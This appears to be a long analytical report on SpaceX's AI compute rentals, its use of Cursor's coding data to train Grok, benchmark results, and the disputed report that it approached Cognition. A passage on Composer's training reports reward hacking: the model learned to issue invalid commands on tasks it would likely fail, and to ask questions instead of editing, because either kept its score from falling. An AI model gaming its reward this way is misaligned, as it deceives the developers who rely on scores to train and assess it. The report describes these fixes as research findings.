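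So the building could be worth more than a billion dollars a month to Anthropic even though it disappointed SpaceX. Anthropic had customers waiting, and new data centres take time to build, even at SpaceX's speed.

But the faults at Colossus 1 cannot explain all the rentals, because Reflection's GB300 systems and part of Anthropic's capacity are at Colossus II. SpaceX was renting out good chips too, which suggests that it had more GPUs than its own researchers could use profitably. Its research team had shrunk. By mid-May fewer than five people worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, down from more than 20 a year earlier, according to 虎嗅网.

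Glitchwire cites unnamed reports that SpaceX's AI division achieved only 11% utilisation of its GPUs. This is weak evidence that the chips were idle, because engineers often use "utilisation" to mean the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. A GPU can run all day and still score low on that measure.

Musk presented the rentals as temporary. On 28 May he wrote that the short term of the Anthropic lease "was our request, not Anthropic's", and he said that SpaceX might take the capacity back. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since SpaceX could have had trouble using Colossus 1 in the spring and still have wanted it back later. It fits less well with SpaceX's later actions, because by October the company had agreed to supply Anthropic with much more capacity and had given up the right to serve notice before January 2027.

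By late November, rentals were competing with SpaceX's own research. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence and that renting out compute might prove more profitable than developing new AI. A month-long training run on 100,000 GPUs uses 73 million GPU-hours, which SpaceX could rent out for about $385 million at Anthropic's June price, or $837 million at Google's. Udinmwen also writes that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from these rentals. That was almost certainly not yet true in the third quarter, when the entire AI division, including X and Grok, brought in only 52% of revenue, but the December fees could make it true.

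### What the contracts gave SpaceX besides money

The prospectus passage on Anthropic and the press accounts of all three contracts describe fees, capacity, dates and exit rights. They do not mention shared data or staff, or a right for SpaceX to buy the customer, all of which SpaceX obtained from Cursor. SpaceX did not file the Anthropic agreements, so outsiders cannot rule out further terms, but a purchase right is very unlikely. SpaceX told the regulator that the agreements were made in the ordinary course of business, which would be hard to defend if they included an option to buy one of the world's most valuable AI companies. Anthropic would also have had to tell its own future shareholders about such an option.

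Ji describes Anthropic as having exclusive access to the GPUs at Colossus 1, so SpaceX cannot rent those chips to anyone else at the same time. This is the only exclusivity reported in the rental deals, and it favours the customer, unlike the exclusivity in Cursor's contract. SpaceX could still sign Google and Reflection for other chips, and Anthropic kept buying compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

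## How Cursor's users supply training data for SpaceX's models

In exchange for GPUs, Cursor gave SpaceX, among other things, records of developers at work, which SpaceX could use to train Grok. SpaceX told investors that coding produces data that is rich in context and that a computer can check. Public code mostly shows finished programs, but records from a code editor also show what the developer wanted, which files mattered, what the AI tried first and how the developer corrected it. Programs, unlike essays, often come with tests that show whether they work.

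### What one coding session leaves behind

An engineer at Cursor asked an AI agent why a job had ended with the message "failed after 3 attempts" when its second and third attempts had succeeded. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the case, which Cursor now uses to test coding models. The engineer wrote only a few lines and pointed the agent to 35 lines of code and the company's logs. Cursor's software sends a request like this to the model along with earlier messages and information about recent files.

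The agent could read and edit files, search the code, run commands and search the web. The logs contained unrelated warnings. The cause was a bug in esbuild, a tool that translates code before it runs. The translated program kept the error from a failed attempt and reported it again after a later attempt had succeeded. In an ordinary session, the agent would next propose a change and run the tests, and the engineer would accept, alter or discard the change. Over the following days, the new code would either stay in the project or be removed.

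Each step leaves a record that a company can use to train a model, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

| Part of the session | Use in imitation | Use in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Request and recent files | The situation the model learns to respond to | A realistic problem to attempt |
| Searches, files read, commands | An example of how to investigate | A penalty for badly formed commands |
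| Proposed change | An example to copy, if it was good | The attempt that receives a score |
| Developer's response | A corrected version to copy | A higher or lower score |
| Test results | A way to pick out good examples | A score for passing or failing |
| Whether the code survives | Another way to pick good examples | A later, more reliable score |

In imitation, the model predicts the next step from the record up to that point, and training raises the probability it gives to the step that was recorded. After many sessions like the esbuild one, a model becomes more likely to check the build tool when the source code looks correct. It can learn this from anyone's work, including another model's, but it also learns any bad habits in the examples.

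In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring attempts. The score, called the reward, can come from tests, a user's response or a mixture of measures.

### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot lets anyone download. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of data, mostly code, then on a smaller set of coding tasks, and finally with reinforcement learning. In the first two stages, the model learned by imitating the data.

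Composer made several attempts at each problem, and Cursor compared their scores. Suppose it makes four attempts at the esbuild bug and two pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all four had passed with the same score, the model would have learned nothing from the comparison.

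Cursor's rewards also cover style, brevity and communication, so attempts that all work can get slightly different scores. Suppose all four attempts pass but two are slightly wordy, and the scores are 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98. Each score is only 0.01 from the average. Some training methods divide that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is plus or minus 1, the same as if two of the four attempts had failed, so a little wordiness would matter as much as a failed test. The Cursor Research Team leaves out the division for this reason.

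Most of this training took place in simulated sessions, in which Composer worked on copies of software projects with the same tools it would have in Cursor. Cursor chose a mix of problems to match what its customers commonly ask for. It never trained on the same prompt twice, so it needed a constant supply of new problems. Developers' requests are an obvious source, although the report does not specify how many came from customers.

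### Training on live responses

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor began training on real users' responses because users are much harder to simulate than computers. Cursor did this first with Tab, the feature that suggests a developer's next edit, and then with Composer.

A simple reward for a suggestion tool could give 3 points for an accepted suggestion, subtract 1 for a rejected one, and give 0 for no suggestion. (These numbers are an illustration, not Cursor's formula.) A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance would earn 0.6 points on average (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1), and one with a 20% chance would lose 0.2. The tool would score highest by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance was above 25%, so this reward trains the model on when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest.

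To update Composer, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from sessions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5 within Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. If the 2.28% is a relative change, developers who had kept 700 of every 1,000 edits would now keep about 716. This gain is small, but the test involved real developers, and Cursor can repeat the process many times.

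The speed of the cycle matters because this method works best when the scored attempts come from the current version of the model. A developer's session with Claude does not show what Composer would have done, or whether the developer would have liked it. Cursor can collect this kind of data only when people use its own models, so SpaceX has a reason to promote them inside the editor. But SpaceX could lose users, and their data, by promoting them too heavily. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reported on 1 December that SpaceX had put the Grok name on a product that developers chose partly because it was neutral between models.

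### When acceptance is a poor measure

A developer may reject a suggestion because they disliked it or because they changed plans. Accepted code may contain a bug that nobody notices for a month. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a separate experiment in which a tool recorded a rejection if the user did not press Tab within 10 seconds. Under that rule, the tool would have recorded a rejection of a good suggestion if the developer was interrupted. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live feedback is noisy and that they need large batches of it to see progress.

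Training can also teach a model to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor at first threw out sessions in which Composer had issued an invalid command. A failed task earned a negative score, but a task with an invalid command earned none, so training made Composer more likely to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. In another case, Composer increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written could not lower its score. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

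Longer tasks will change the feedback again. Users usually respond to Composer within an hour, but an agent that works alone for half a day gets far fewer responses. Jackson and colleagues expect each response to be more informative, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

### Privacy and what SpaceX may use

Cursor promised users who turned on its Privacy Mode that neither it nor any third party would train on their code. Its commercial terms reportedly ruled out training as well. These restrictions could exclude much of the most useful work, because professional teams tend to have the large, complicated projects on which coding agents still struggle. Business customers provided most of Cursor's revenue. If most of them kept their code out of training, SpaceX would have learned disproportionately from individual developers.

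It is unclear what Cursor data SpaceX used. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), written for the European market, lists "anonymized Cursor workflow data" among the additions for Grok 4.6. It does not define "workflow data", which could mean anything from lists of commands to whole files. Removing a developer's name also does little to protect a trade secret in the code.

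The summary does not name Cursor as a source for the earlier Grok 4.5, but Cursor wrote in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering "a wide-range of user interactions with codebases and software tools". The summary may include this data under its general heading for third-party data, since SpaceX did not yet own Cursor. The blogger onyxdigital asked both companies which categories of data made up those trillions of tokens in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*.

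SpaceX's AI division was already secretive about user data before it worked with Cursor. In December 2025 the *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, scored it zero on disclosing which user data it trained on.

The newest data in Grok 4.6 dates from June 2026, two months before SpaceX completed the purchase, so neither Grok 4.5 nor Grok 4.6 shows how SpaceX treats Cursor's users now that it owns the company. A merger does not normally cancel promises in existing contracts, but Cursor could change its terms for future sessions.

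### The models SpaceX and Cursor trained together

Before the first joint release, Musk wrote that SpaceX had finished training a new base model, V9-Medium, and had added "a lot of Cursor data" in supplementary training. According to Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, the model had 1.5 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was three times the size of the model Grok then used. It was almost certainly the basis for Grok 4.5, which SpaceX and Cursor released on 8 July as their first jointly trained model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk called it "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper than Anthropic's Opus models.

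Grok 4.5 scored lower in independent tests. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, it scored 62% when its developer ran the test but 53% on a neutral version, according to handyai in *Model Drop*. Datacurve, which runs DeepSWE, later measured 54%. Many gaps between competing models are smaller than this difference of eight or nine points.

Cursor also disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's test of coding agents, which draws on real sessions from the company's engineers. Cursor left the CursorBench result out of the announcement and removed the code from the training data for future models.

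Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) includes several coding tests that outside companies ran:

| Test and tester | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition | 56.6% | 61.3% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
| APEX-SWE, Mercor | 53.6% | 56.4% | Claude Opus 5, 63.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, Datacurve | 54.0% | 65.9% | Claude Opus 5, 74.0% |
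| SWE-Marathon 1.1, Abundant AI | 29.4% | 31.9% | Claude Opus 5, 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, Harbor | 15.7% | 26.0% | Claude Opus 5, 43.5% |

Grok 4.6 improved on all five tests but trailed an Anthropic model on each. The gap was smallest on FrontierCode, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the AI's changes, and largest on SWE-Marathon, which involves hours of work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Grok, because SpaceX reports Grok's scores at "high" effort and its competitors' at "max".

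Two days after the release, on the day SpaceX completed the purchase, Musk told Cursor's staff that the AI division had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

The FrontierCode result also shows that Cognition was testing SpaceX's models shortly before Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had approached it. Such testing is normal for a company that runs a benchmark, so it doesn't indicate whether the two companies discussed a purchase.

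On CursorBench 3.2, which Cursor ran itself, Grok 4.6 came first with 70.8% at its highest effort setting. This result needs more caution than the others because SpaceX built Grok 4.6 from the trained Grok 4.5, so removing Cursor's code from later data would not have removed what the model had already learned from that code. On the newer CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 40.4%, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had beaten on the older version. Leakage could explain the change in ranking, but so could the new tasks or Grok 4.6's lower effort setting.

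The next joint model, Grok 4.7, used a larger base model and a longer period of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that it scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0 and 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Grok 4.6 scored 20.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% and 57.9% on the same tests. The developers published these figures themselves, and one of them, Cursor, designed CursorBench.

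When Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor said it would also keep offering Composer 2.5, part of its cheaper Composer line, and release more models of that size. Composer 2.5 came third on a ranking of coding agents by the independent tester Artificial Analysis and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model used the same Kimi base as Composer 2, and Cursor did not disclose what data it had added.

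### Better data or more compute?

The Grok models improved after SpaceX began using Cursor's data, but SpaceX changed many other things at the same time.

| Model | Base model | Cursor data | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | New, three times the size of the previous one | Trillions of tokens | New problems for reinforcement learning |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | Anonymised workflow data | Longer training, better methods, examples written by Grok 4.5 |
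| Grok 4.7 | New and larger again | Amount not disclosed | Longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks |

Compute alone could have produced much of the gain. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. SpaceX's prospectus describes compute as "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence" for complex reasoning and agents. Even Composer's progress is hard to attribute to data. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* reported a plan to give Cursor tens of thousands of GPUs to train Composer 2.5.

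To separate the two effects, SpaceX would have to train the same base model twice with the same amount of compute, once with Cursor's data and once with other good code. The DeepSWE score rose from about 54% for Grok 4.5 to 66% for Grok 4.6. The new Cursor data would have added two points if a version without it had scored 64%, or ten points if that version had scored 56%. The published scores fit either case, and neither company has released such a comparison.

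Cursor's data probably does not explain all of Grok 4.6's gains, because the model also improved at work that has little to do with coding. Its rating on an Artificial Analysis test of office documents rose from 1,526 to 1,753, and its score on a legal test rose from 12.9% to 15.8%. Coding practice may help a model use tools in office work, but software development records probably taught it little about legal work. The longer training and other new data are more likely explanations for those gains.

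Composer 2 provides better evidence that training on coding work in particular helps, because its base model, Kimi K2.5, is public. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with Kimi's 36.0%. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench it scored 73.7%, while Kimi scored 65.1% when Cursor ran the test and 73.0% when Kimi's developer did. The gain was much larger on tasks from Cursor's own sessions than on public ones. Matching the training to Cursor's users could explain this difference, but so could Composer adapting to Cursor's tools and style of test. Composer 2 also received more training than Kimi, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data either.

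The A/B test of Composer 1.5 comes closest to measuring what users' responses add, and it showed gains of only 2% to 3% in code kept and complaints avoided. Gains of that size could become very valuable over hundreds of cycles, but only if they keep adding up after the easy improvements run out. SpaceX could use the data before it owned Cursor, under a contract the two companies had signed in April, and it released both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 before the purchase closed.

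## The report of an approach to Cognition and the denials, August 2026

Bloomberg published its story about Cognition on Wednesday 19 August. Rebecca Torrence, one of the three reporters, announced it on X, writing "SpaceX tried to acquire Cognition" and describing this as "on the heels of" the Cursor deal. Wu (2026) quoted her post the same day and replied, "This is not true". He expressed his respect for the SpaceX team and added that Cognition "is not for sale and we haven't been talking".

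A saved copy of Wu's post gives the time as 7:53 PM but no time zone. It seems most likely to be UTC, which would mean Wu posted just before 1 PM in California. It can't be New York or California time, because 中财网's *SpaceX收购AI编码公司Cognition传闻遭否认* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial site, reported the denial at 6:41 AM on 20 August in Beijing, which was 6:41 PM on 19 August in New York.

Musk had replied to Wu by the next morning. Webull reported on 20 August, before the US stock market opened, that he wrote, "What Scott says is accurate." He said SpaceX had not talked to Cognition about "anything except making sure Grok works well for their needs". Readers on X also attached a note to Torrence's post, but it cites only Wu's denial and so adds no evidence.

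Both companies apparently had a chance to deny the story earlier. Neither answered requests for comment, according to 金融界's *600亿美元吞下Cursor之后，SpaceX欲吞下彼得·蒂尔支持的Cognition! 马斯克剑指万亿美元AI帝国* (2026), a Chinese account with unusually careful attribution. Companies often ignore such requests, and reporters sometimes allow very little time, so their silence doesn't mean much by itself.

### Bloomberg's claims and their sources

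All of Bloomberg's sources on the approach asked to remain anonymous because the information was not public. Nothing indicates whether they worked for SpaceX, Cognition, an investor or a bank.

The main claim in the accounts of Bloomberg's story was that SpaceX had recently contacted Cognition about a possible purchase. 金融界 attributes this to people familiar with the matter. None of the accounts gives a price or a date, or names anyone who made or received the approach. It could have been anything from a letter to Wu to a question to one of Cognition's investors.

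According to 金融界, one person said that Cognition did not engage with the proposal. Another Chinese account, 财联社's *SpaceX持续瞄准AI编程赛道 据称曾洽谈再收购一家初创公司* (2026), attributes the claim to informed sources, in wording that could mean one person or several.

Accounts differ on the state of any acquisition talks. 中财网 wrote that the talks had stopped, without naming the outlet it relied on, and AskFuzz described them as stalled and "no longer active". Both descriptions imply that talks had begun. 金融界 and The Next Web's *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition* report only that Cognition did not engage, which would mean that no talks had started. It is safest to say that nobody was negotiating a purchase on 19 August. It is much less clear whether anyone had done so before.

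The companies were reportedly still discussing ways to cooperate, possibly including Cognition using SpaceX's compute. *스페이스X, AI 코딩 코그니션 인수 타진했다 거절당해…협력 논의는 계속* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, attributes this claim to more than one source, but 金融界's wording could refer only to the person who said that Cognition had not engaged.

财联社 also relays that SpaceX was interested in Cognition's commercial progress as well as its technology. The source may have heard this from someone at SpaceX, although an investor or a banker could have guessed it.

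### How the accounts differ

| Question | Bloomberg's sources | Wu | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did SpaceX raise the idea of a purchase? | Yes, recently | "This is not true" | No |
| Did the companies discuss one? | Cognition did not engage | "we haven't been talking" | No |
| Is Cognition for sale? | Not reported | No | Agrees with Wu |
| Did they discuss Grok? | Not reported | Not mentioned | Yes |
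| Did they discuss compute? | Yes, as a possible form of cooperation | Not mentioned | No, if he meant his words exactly |

All three accounts are consistent with the companies never having negotiated a purchase. They conflict on whether SpaceX ever raised the subject and whether the companies were discussing compute.

Wu's statement and Musk's don't quite match either. Wu said "we haven't been talking," but Musk acknowledged conversations about Grok. Wu presumably meant that the companies hadn't discussed a sale. Contact about Grok is plausible, given Cognition's benchmark tests of Grok 4.6.

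Wu's denial may not cover everything that was reported. He was replying to Torrence's post, which claimed SpaceX "tried to acquire" his company and so suggests a serious attempt. The story, as other outlets relay it, described a contact about a potential acquisition. If someone at SpaceX had once asked whether Cognition might consider selling, Wu could fairly have rejected Torrence's wording while knowing that the milder version was true. But he could also have been rejecting both.

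Musk's statement is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's report because he excluded every subject except Grok. He and Bloomberg's sources may have been describing the same discussions in different terms. If Cognition wanted to offer Grok to many of its customers, it would need reliable access to the model, which SpaceX would provide from its own GPUs. Someone could describe this either as making Grok work for Cognition or as letting Cognition use SpaceX's compute. A plan for Cognition to rent GPUs and run its own models on them would not fit Musk's statement.

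Some foreign coverage hid these ambiguities. 金融界 and 财联社 both translate "we haven't been talking" as saying that Cognition had not been negotiating on the matter. That is a reasonable guess at what Wu meant, but narrower than what he wrote. 金融界 also has Wu saying that Cognition would not sell "now", a word he did not use.

### When SpaceX might have made the approach

None of the accounts gives a date for SpaceX's approach to Cognition. Many put it five days after SpaceX bought Cursor, including The Next Web in its headline and the line below, but five days is the time between the closing of the Cursor purchase on 14 August and Bloomberg's story on 19 August. Zhitong Finance's *After swallowing Cursor for 60 billion dollars*, an English version of the text that 金融界 published, says SpaceX contacted Cognition "recently", which could mean the week before or a month or two before.

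Torrence's phrase "on the heels of its $60B deal" could refer to the April option, the June merger agreement or the August closing. 이 correctly wrote that the *report* came days after SpaceX completed the purchase.

The timing of the approach affects what one can infer from it. The Next Web argued that buying a second coding company so quickly "says something about the first", which implies that SpaceX was dissatisfied with Cursor. SpaceX would have reached that judgement after only five days of ownership. If it contacted Cognition in July, it did so before it owned Cursor, while it was still waiting for the authorities to clear that purchase. It would then look more like a company that had planned to buy several coding businesses than one correcting a mistake.

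### Headlines that went beyond the evidence

Outlets that retold the story exaggerated it in other ways besides the wrong date. Wallstreetcn's *Musk Seeks Breakthrough in AI Coding* (2026) described SpaceX as "launching a takeover bid". A bid is an offer to buy, normally at a stated price, and no account of Bloomberg's story mentions one. Zhitong Finance wrote in its headline that SpaceX wants to "swallow" Cognition, but its article describes a past contact that Cognition had not taken up.

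Several outlets also reported Wu's denial as a refusal, although his position was that there had been nothing to refuse. Wallstreetcn wrote that he had issued a "firm rejection", in quotation marks, but Wu's post does not contain those words. 이's headline said SpaceX had sounded out a purchase and been turned down. That is closer to Bloomberg's account, but Bloomberg's sources said only that Cognition had not engaged, which could mean that it never replied.

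Wallstreetcn, 이, 财联社 and The Next Web made this misreading easy. They left out "This is not true" and quoted only his statement that Cognition was not for sale and had not been in talks, which makes the post read like a reply to an offer.

中财网 made a different mistake. Its headline said Cognition had denied the rumour, but its text reported as fact that acquisition talks had stopped. Webull's headline was among the more accurate because it attributed the denial to Musk and included his comment about Grok, which few others reported. 财联社 did not mention Musk's reply, although it published its article at 2:31 AM on 21 August in Beijing (the afternoon of 20 August in New York), hours after Webull had quoted the reply.

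### Whether Bloomberg changed its story

Bloomberg does not appear to have corrected or withdrawn the report, or to have published further evidence for it. It may have updated the story with Wu's response. That would explain why so many outlets quoted the same part of his post, and it would mean that Bloomberg's editors saw the denial and left the claims unchanged. Editors usually do this when they still trust their sources, but outsiders learn nothing new from it about what those sources knew.

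More than three months later, *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) stated as fact that SpaceX had approached Cognition days after buying Cursor and that Cognition "did not pursue a deal". The article omits both denials. For the approach, it links to The Next Web's own August article, the one with the mistaken date, so it is not a second source. It cites Bloomberg only for Cognition's new funding round, though readers could take the citation to mean that Bloomberg had also confirmed the approach.

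### The record of Bloomberg, Wu and Musk

Bloomberg had used anonymous sources for several earlier stories about SpaceX's purchases, and most of the details were correct. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Is Said in Advanced Talks to Combine SpaceX, xAI* (2026), published on 2 February, reported that the companies might announce a merger that week. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect the same day.

Bloomberg's reporting on Cursor was good but not perfect. Its first story about the purchase option, in April, relied on an announcement by SpaceX, so it doesn't show how reliable Bloomberg's anonymous sources are. *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) is a better test because it cited people familiar with the matter on 19 May.

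| Bloomberg's report of 19 May | What happened |
|---|---|
| SpaceX would list its shares on 12 June | It did |
| SpaceX would go ahead with the purchase 30 days after listing | It signed the merger agreement after four days and completed the purchase after 63 |
| It was on track to acquire Cursor in July | It completed the purchase on 14 August |
| It would owe Cursor $10 billion in cash if the deal failed | The fees in the contract came to $10 billion, payable in cash once SpaceX had listed |

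The 30 days probably came from SpaceX's deadline for using its purchase option. Bloomberg's sources seem to have known the contract's main terms but misunderstood how one of them worked, or Bloomberg misunderstood the sources. A similar mistake about Cognition could have made a casual question sound like an approach, or an approach sound like an attempt to acquire the company.

Bloomberg also had good sources on Cognition's finances. In April it reported that the company was in talks to raise money at a $25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cognition, creator of the AI software engineer Devin* (2026). A month later Cognition announced a round at $26 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026). Bloomberg's November report of talks at about $75 billion was just as close to the final figure. Sources who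 knew this much about Cognition's fundraising could well have known if SpaceX had asked about buying the company.

They might also have had a reason to spread the story. In August, Cognition was in early talks with investors about a new funding round, and interest from a buyer as rich as SpaceX could help justify a higher price. Newsquawk's *SpaceX (SPCX) attempted to acquire AI coding startup Cognition, Bloomberg reports*, a note for traders, says that reports of failed talks have tended to come from the target company or its backers, and warns that denials often follow single-source reports. But the note describes both companies as private, two months after SpaceX had listed, so it was probably drawing on a general pattern rather than knowledge of this case.

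Bloomberg's good record on completed deals is weaker support for a report about a deal that didn't happen. When SpaceX bought xAI and Cursor, its announcements and filings let anyone check what Bloomberg had reported. An approach that doesn't lead to a deal produces no announcement, and companies rarely choose to disclose one.

Wu had consistently said he wanted to keep Cognition independent. In May he told Bloomberg that the new funding allowed the company to "stay independent and continue as an independent business". 财联社 reports that he had told both investors and the public that he did not intend to sell. This makes it easy to believe that he would have ignored an approach from SpaceX, but it is much weaker evidence that SpaceX never made one, because buyers do approach companies whose founders don't want to sell.

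Wu had reason to deny the story whether or not it was true, because customers and employees might have worried that Cognition would soon belong to the owner of Cursor. But lying outright would have been risky while he was raising money, since investors could ask him privately about any contact with SpaceX. That risk is a reason to take his denial seriously, and perhaps also to read it closely, because a carefully worded denial would have reassured customers without the same risk.

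The available examples of Musk's earlier denials don't help much. In 2024 The Information reported that xAI, then still a separate company, was considering buying the chatbot maker Character.AI. Musk denied it, according to Reuters' *Musk denies report xAI is considering acquiring Character.AI*. xAI never bought the company, and Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders that August. This outcome is equally consistent with the denial and the report, since xAI could have considered a purchase and then dropped the idea. *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (Riley, 2026) covered a similar dispute in July 2026, also about something that had supposedly happened in private, where outsiders could not check it.

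As the head of a listed company, Musk also had some legal reason to be accurate, though the legal risk of a loosely worded denial was probably small. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had publicly denied being in merger talks, the US Supreme Court decided that whether such talks matter to investors depends on how likely the merger is and how large it would be for the company. A $40 billion purchase of Cognition would have equalled about 2% of SpaceX's market value at the time, and an approach that Cognition had not taken up was unlikely to lead to a purchase.

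### Possible explanations

An informal approach that never became talks would explain most of the evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a SpaceX executive asked one of Cognition's investors in July whether Wu might sell, and the investor said no. Bloomberg's sources could describe this as an approach that Cognition did not take up. Wu could truthfully write that the companies had not been talking, and Musk could say that SpaceX had discussed only Grok with Cognition, because an investor is not the company. Both chief executives might also have been unaware of the question. This explanation does not account for the reported compute discussions, which Musk's statement seems to rule out. It also makes Wu's "This is not true" rather misleading if he knew about the contact.

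A more direct approach is possible if Wu was denying only negotiations and not all contact. He wrote that Cognition was not for sale and had not been talking, but he did not write that SpaceX had never contacted him about a purchase. If SpaceX had sent him a proposal and he had ignored it, everything he wrote after "This is not true" would still be accurate. Musk's denial is harder to reconcile with such an approach because it was not limited to negotiations. It could be literally true if SpaceX sent a message and got no reply, since that is not a conversation, but this is a strained reading of a short social media post, and there is no evidence that Musk chose his words so carefully.

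If Bloomberg's report was mistaken, both denials can be read literally. Someone who heard that SpaceX was discussing compute with Cognition might have assumed that it also wanted a purchase option like the one it had obtained from Cursor. But Musk's statement would still conflict with the story on compute, even if he was right about the purchase. Bloomberg would also have had to get the same wrong information from more than one person, or rely on people who had all heard it from the same place. Such a mistake would not easily explain the detail that Cognition had failed to engage, which implies that there was a specific proposal to respond to.

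An informal approach is probably the most likely of these, because it only requires people to have used words like "tried" and "talking" loosely. Bloomberg's track record also supports it somewhat. But it is far from proven, because the evidence for an approach comes from anonymous statements reported by one news organisation, and the two people best placed to know have contradicted them on the record.

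Bloomberg published its report, based on anonymous sources, on 19 August. Wu and Musk publicly denied it within about a day, though Musk confirmed that the companies had been in contact about Grok. Neither company has announced an offer, a price or an agreement to negotiate. Whether SpaceX ever asked to buy Cognition, and if so when, remains unknown.

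## The argument that SpaceX was trading computing power for ownership

On 19 August, the day Bloomberg reported SpaceX's approach to Cognition, RuntimeWire published an article connecting the approach with the purchase of Cursor. It argued that SpaceX was using its large supply of GPUs, which coding companies badly needed, to gain ownership of coding products, access to the developers who use them, and training data. Its main example was Cursor, and it took the approach to Cognition as a sign that SpaceX meant to do the same with other companies.

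The argument fits the Cursor deal well because SpaceX supplied GPUs and obtained a purchase option at the same time. RuntimeWire concedes that no comparable terms with Cognition are known. It does not mention the denials by Wu and Musk, though Musk's may have come too late for an article published that day.

For the argument to work, five things have to be true:

1. Coding companies cannot easily get enough compute elsewhere.
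2. SpaceX uses its compute to gain rights beyond rent.
3. Owning a coding company gives SpaceX distribution, an established route to customers, that a supply contract would not.
4. Ownership also gives SpaceX training data on better terms.
5. The approach to Cognition shows that this is a general strategy.

### How short of compute the coding companies were

Cursor said in April that a lack of compute had limited its models, and there is older evidence that small AI companies struggled to get GPUs. In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied internal documents from three large cloud companies and two AI developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (FTC, 2025) reports that one cloud company admitted in 2023 that it could not serve startups needing bursts of GPU capacity but unable to commit to long contracts. A company that wants to train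 one coding model for a few weeks is in much the same position.

But by the summer of 2026 a young company could rent good GPUs from SpaceX itself. Reflection AI was paying $150 million a month, and Cursor's $2.7 billion in cash would have covered that rent for 18 months. Cursor was also serving customers at a loss, though, and needed a larger cluster than Reflection's to compete with Anthropic, so its shortage of compute was partly a shortage of money.

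This doesn't weaken RuntimeWire's argument much, because a company that can't spare the cash has more reason to trade something else for GPUs, such as data or an option on its shares.

The argument is harder to apply to Cognition, because Devin combines other companies' models with Cognition's own, and those companies already provide much of the compute it depends on. If the reported discussions about using SpaceX's GPUs took place, Cognition was interested in more capacity, but that doesn't show it needed the capacity badly enough to consider selling the company.

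### What SpaceX received for its GPUs

Of SpaceX's four large compute customers, only Cursor is known to have given it a right to buy the company. Anthropic, Google and Reflection paid cash, so any policy of trading compute for ownership did not apply to most of these customers.

RuntimeWire's defenders could reply that a supplier asks for ownership only when it might get it. Anthropic and Google could pay, and SpaceX could not realistically have bought either. Reflection was small enough to buy, but it had a far smaller audience than Cursor, which had more than a million daily users according to PitchBook. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim considerably. SpaceX would then seek ownership only from compute customers with many developers and little spare cash, and Cursor is the only known example.

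SpaceX paid for Cursor with shares, and the computing power it provided was probably worth little compared with the $60 billion purchase price. SpaceX has not disclosed how many GPUs Cursor used. If Cursor used 50,000 for the 115 days between the announcement in April and the closing in August, that would be 138 million GPU-hours, which would have cost about $730 million at the price Anthropic agreed to pay in June. Even twice as many GPU-hours would have been worth less than 2.5% of the purchase price.

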